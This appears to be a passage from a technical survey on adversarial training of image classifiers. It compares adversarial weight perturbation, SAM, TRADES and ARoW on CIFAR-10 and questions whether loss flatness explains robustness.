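On CIFAR-10, AWP reduced the late-training drop in robust accuracy from 8.4 points to 0.7. It also improved the best checkpoint by 2.6 points, so it does more than replace early stopping. On SVHN, accuracy still fell by 3.3 points after its peak.

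Both PGD-AT and TRADES improved clearly with a radius γ between 0.001 and 0.005, but at γ = 0.02, PGD-AT became less robust even on the training images. The best γ differed between the two losses, so a fair comparison would require tuning γ, or SAM's ρ, separately for each loss.

### ARoW with AWP

Yang and colleagues tested AWP with TRADES and ARoW on a ResNet-18. The table compares those runs with their main ResNet-18 results. Standard errors are in brackets.

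| Method | Standard (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | 82.41 (0.07) | 52.68 (0.22) | 49.63 (0.25) |
| TRADES with AWP | 82.10 (0.09) | 53.56 (0.18) | 49.56 (0.23) |
| ARoW | 82.53 (0.13) | 55.08 (0.16) | 51.33 (0.18) |
| ARoW with AWP | 84.98 (0.11) | 55.55 (0.15) | 50.64 (0.18) |

With AWP, ARoW beats TRADES by 2.9 points in standard accuracy and 1.1 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack difference is nearly four times its standard error, so ARoW's advantage remains after the change of optimiser.

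AWP helped both TRADES and ARoW under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, it left accuracy unchanged within the margin of error for TRADES and lowered it by 0.7 points for ARoW, so these results do not support Yang and colleagues' statement that AWP helps both methods.

This doesn't mean that AWP harms ARoW, because other settings changed too. The runs with AWP used γ = 0.005 and no weight averaging, whereas the main CIFAR-10 experiments used averaging. For TRADES, the comparison is therefore roughly between AWP and averaging, which performed equally well. The effect of adding AWP to a TRADES or ARoW run without averaging on this network is unknown.

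ARoW's printed objective with AWP also changes the clean loss, from the label-smoothed cross-entropy of the main experiments to plain cross-entropy. If the code follows this formula, ARoW beat TRADES here without label smoothing, which would make its lead more impressive.

The penalty weight λ probably differed as well. The main ARoW result matches the run at λ = 5, but Yang and colleagues don't state λ for the runs with AWP. ARoW's standard accuracy with AWP was 84.98%, which suggests a λ near 3, since ARoW without AWP reached only 82.53% at λ = 5. At λ = 3, ARoW without AWP had 84.65% standard accuracy, 54.23% under PGD-20 and 50.11% under AutoAttack. If the AWP run also used λ = 3, AWP improved these figures by 0.3, 1.3 and 0.5 points.

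The printed objective also settles which weights to use for the factor 1 − p_y(x′). It computes this factor at the original weights, and the cross-entropy and KL divergence at the shifted weights. The weight shift therefore can't raise the loss by making an image look less robust, which would increase its penalty. Yang and colleagues don't compare this with recomputing the factor at the shifted weights. In the worked step, the two values differed by less than 2%.

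None of these experiments tests all four losses in the same outer loop. Wu and colleagues covered PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, three years before the current version of ARoW, while Yang and colleagues covered only TRADES and ARoW, on a smaller network. Both used AWP's relative radius instead of SAM's fixed one. TRADES is the only loss in both experiments, and AWP improved it by 3.1 points in one and not at all in the other, so comparing results through TRADES can't reliably rank ARoW against PGD-AT or MART.

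### Does flatness cause robustness?

AWP improves robustness and also produces flatter minima, but the flatter minima may not explain the gain in robustness. To look for a general relationship, Stutz and colleagues measured flatness in many adversarially trained networks. They computed how much the cross-entropy on adversarial images rises when the weights change, generating new attacks for each change. Their average-case measure uses random changes of up to half the norm of each layer's weights. Their worst-case measure uses the most harmful change found within 0.075% of that norm.

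The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The robust error is the error rate under AutoAttack. For both rises, lower means flatter.

| Method | Robust error, end of training (%) | Average rise | Worst-case rise | Robust error, early stopping (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT | 62.8 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6 |
| MART | 61.0 | 0.73 | 3.17 | 54.7 |
| TRADES | 56.7 | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4 |
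| PGD-AT with AWP | 54.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6 |

The three methods with lower robust error at the end of training are also flatter than PGD-AT. Across all the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, the correlation between cross-entropy on attacked test images and average-case flatness was 0.85. For worst-case flatness, which AWP is designed to improve, it was only 0.54. TRADES without AWP has a smaller worst-case rise in loss than PGD-AT with AWP.

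The theory behind AWP also fits average weight perturbations better than worst-case ones. Wu and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error of a randomly perturbed network on new data. In that bound, the gap between training and test error depends on the average rise in robust 0-1 error under random weight changes. AWP lowers the worst rise because the average can't exceed it.

Early stopping removes most of the differences in the table. The robust errors then lie between 53.4% and 54.7%, and each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points because it was measured on only 1,000 test images. Flatness therefore mainly separates networks that have overfitted from those that have not. Overfitting could cause both the sharpness and the loss of robustness.

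Confidence could also produce part of the correlation. Scaling up the logits usually increases both the cross-entropy on misclassified images and how much that loss changes when the weights move. Overconfident networks would then score badly on both measures even if they were no easier to fool.

Experiments that change flatness directly, such as AWP, are better evidence. But other results from Wu and colleagues show that flatness isn't enough. PGD-AT with early stopping had the flattest loss of the five methods they compared, but not the highest robust accuracy. Random weight changes during training made the loss about as flat as AWP did only when they were as large as the weights themselves (γ = 1), and at that size robust accuracy fell. Wu and colleagues explain that flatness narrows the gap between training and test robustness, which helps only if the network is robust on the training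 images.

*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), a much larger study by Kim, Park and colleagues, casts doubt even on the link with this gap. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, batch size, data and number of attack steps. Each network used ordinary training, PGD-AT, TRADES or MART, with either standard gradient descent or AWP. They compared the robust generalisation gap (robust error on test images minus robust error on training images) with many measures proposed to predict it.

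Their statistic is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are reversed.

| Measure on the training images | Rank correlation with the gap |
| --- | --- |
| Average flatness measure (higher means sharper) | −0.36 |
| Estimated sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness measure, attacked images | 0.59 |
| Average cross-entropy, attacked images | −0.78 |

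By the first two measures, sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The PAC-Bayes measure agrees with the theory, so whether flatter networks have smaller gaps depends on how one defines flatness. The best predictor of the gap was how badly the network fitted the attacked training images. A small gap is not in itself a sign of robustness, because a network that has learned little can have a small gap by doing poorly on both training and new images.

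Kim et al. and Stutz et al. don't directly contradict each other, because one study predicts a gap in error rates and the other predicts the loss on test images. Kim et al. also measured robustness only with PGD-10, which could overstate it, particularly for MART. Still, their results make it hard to treat flatness as a general cause of robustness. AWP's benefits are well supported, but the reason for them is less certain.

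### SAM without an attack

If robustness to weight changes carried over to input changes, SAM should make a network more robust even without adversarial training. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that SAM does this within narrow limits. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it at a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. For AutoAttack, they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 32/255.

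| Training | Standard (%) | PGD-10, radius 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, length 32/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 94.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
| PGD-AT, ε = 8/255 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.5 |

SAM with ρ = 0.4 gained 20 points of accuracy under AutoAttack without losing standard accuracy, but it remained almost 28 points behind PGD-AT even against these weak perturbations. The paper also gives two AutoAttack accuracies for SAM with ρ = 0.3, 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another.

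Zhang, He and colleagues start their explanation with a single layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Changing either the input or the weights changes the product, so training the later layers to tolerate one kind of change should help them tolerate the other.

They make this precise for a linear classifier. One feature usually indicates the right class, and a small attack can't reverse it. Many other features are individually weak. They average η in the direction of the true class, and an attack can push them the other way. Robustness depends on the weight of the strong feature relative to the weak ones. Adversarial training with radius ε multiplies this ratio by η/(η − ε), so a radius of half η doubles it. SAM with a small radius ρ multiplies it by only about 1 + (2/3)ρ², an increase of 0.2% for ρ = 0.05.

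In this model, SAM improves robustness, but far less than training on attacked inputs does, so it can't replace the inner maximisation in any of the four losses. The model also suggests that perturbing the weights can improve robustness by means other than reducing overfitting, which could explain part of AWP's gain at the best checkpoint.

### Doubts about what SAM and flatness measure

Two papers from 2026 question the connection between SAM's update, flatness and robustness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, argue that SAM responds mostly to the size of the gradient. For a small shift v = ρ · g / ‖g‖, the loss at the shifted weights is approximately

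L(θ + v) ≈ L(θ) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ vᵀHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Flatness is a matter of the last term, the curvature, but ρ‖g‖ is larger for most of training. The curvature term becomes comparable only late, when the gradients are small. In the worked step, ρ‖g‖ accounts for more than 99% of the rise in the loss from 0.341 to 0.347.

To correct this, Wang, Liu and colleagues fix the expected rise in the loss instead of the radius, so the shift grows as the gradient shrinks. Their analysis concerns a general training loss. In adversarial training, the loss on attacked images usually stays well above zero, so gradients may remain large and curvature may matter even less. If so, the benefit of AWP could come partly from penalising large gradients, which would help explain why flatness measures predict robustness unreliably.

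The other objection is to treating flatness as a guarantee. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a measure based on the size of the last layer's weights. Walter and colleagues had used this measure to derive a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation should raise the loss beyond a set limit. Their derivation assumes that each example's gradient is zero when the average training loss is at its minimum, which is false whenever the gradients of different examples cancel.

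Opazo gives a counterexample with three identical inputs, x = 1, two labelled as class 1 and one as class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. The gradients for the two classes then point in opposite directions and the average over the three examples is zero, but none of the individual gradients is zero. Moving one of the class 1 inputs from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the formula's upper bound.

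The measure can also change while the network's predictions stay the same. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount, so the softmax output is unchanged, but the measure can become arbitrarily large.

The failed guarantee doesn't affect SAM or AWP, because they evaluate the loss directly at the perturbed weights. The second problem does affect AWP, because adding the same vector to every class's last-layer weights changes their norm, and therefore AWP's radius, without changing the classifier. SAM's fixed radius avoids this, but its effect depends on how the network divides its scale between layers, which AWP's relative radius corrects for. The problem for AWP is probably minor, since weight decay shrinks any component that all the classes share.
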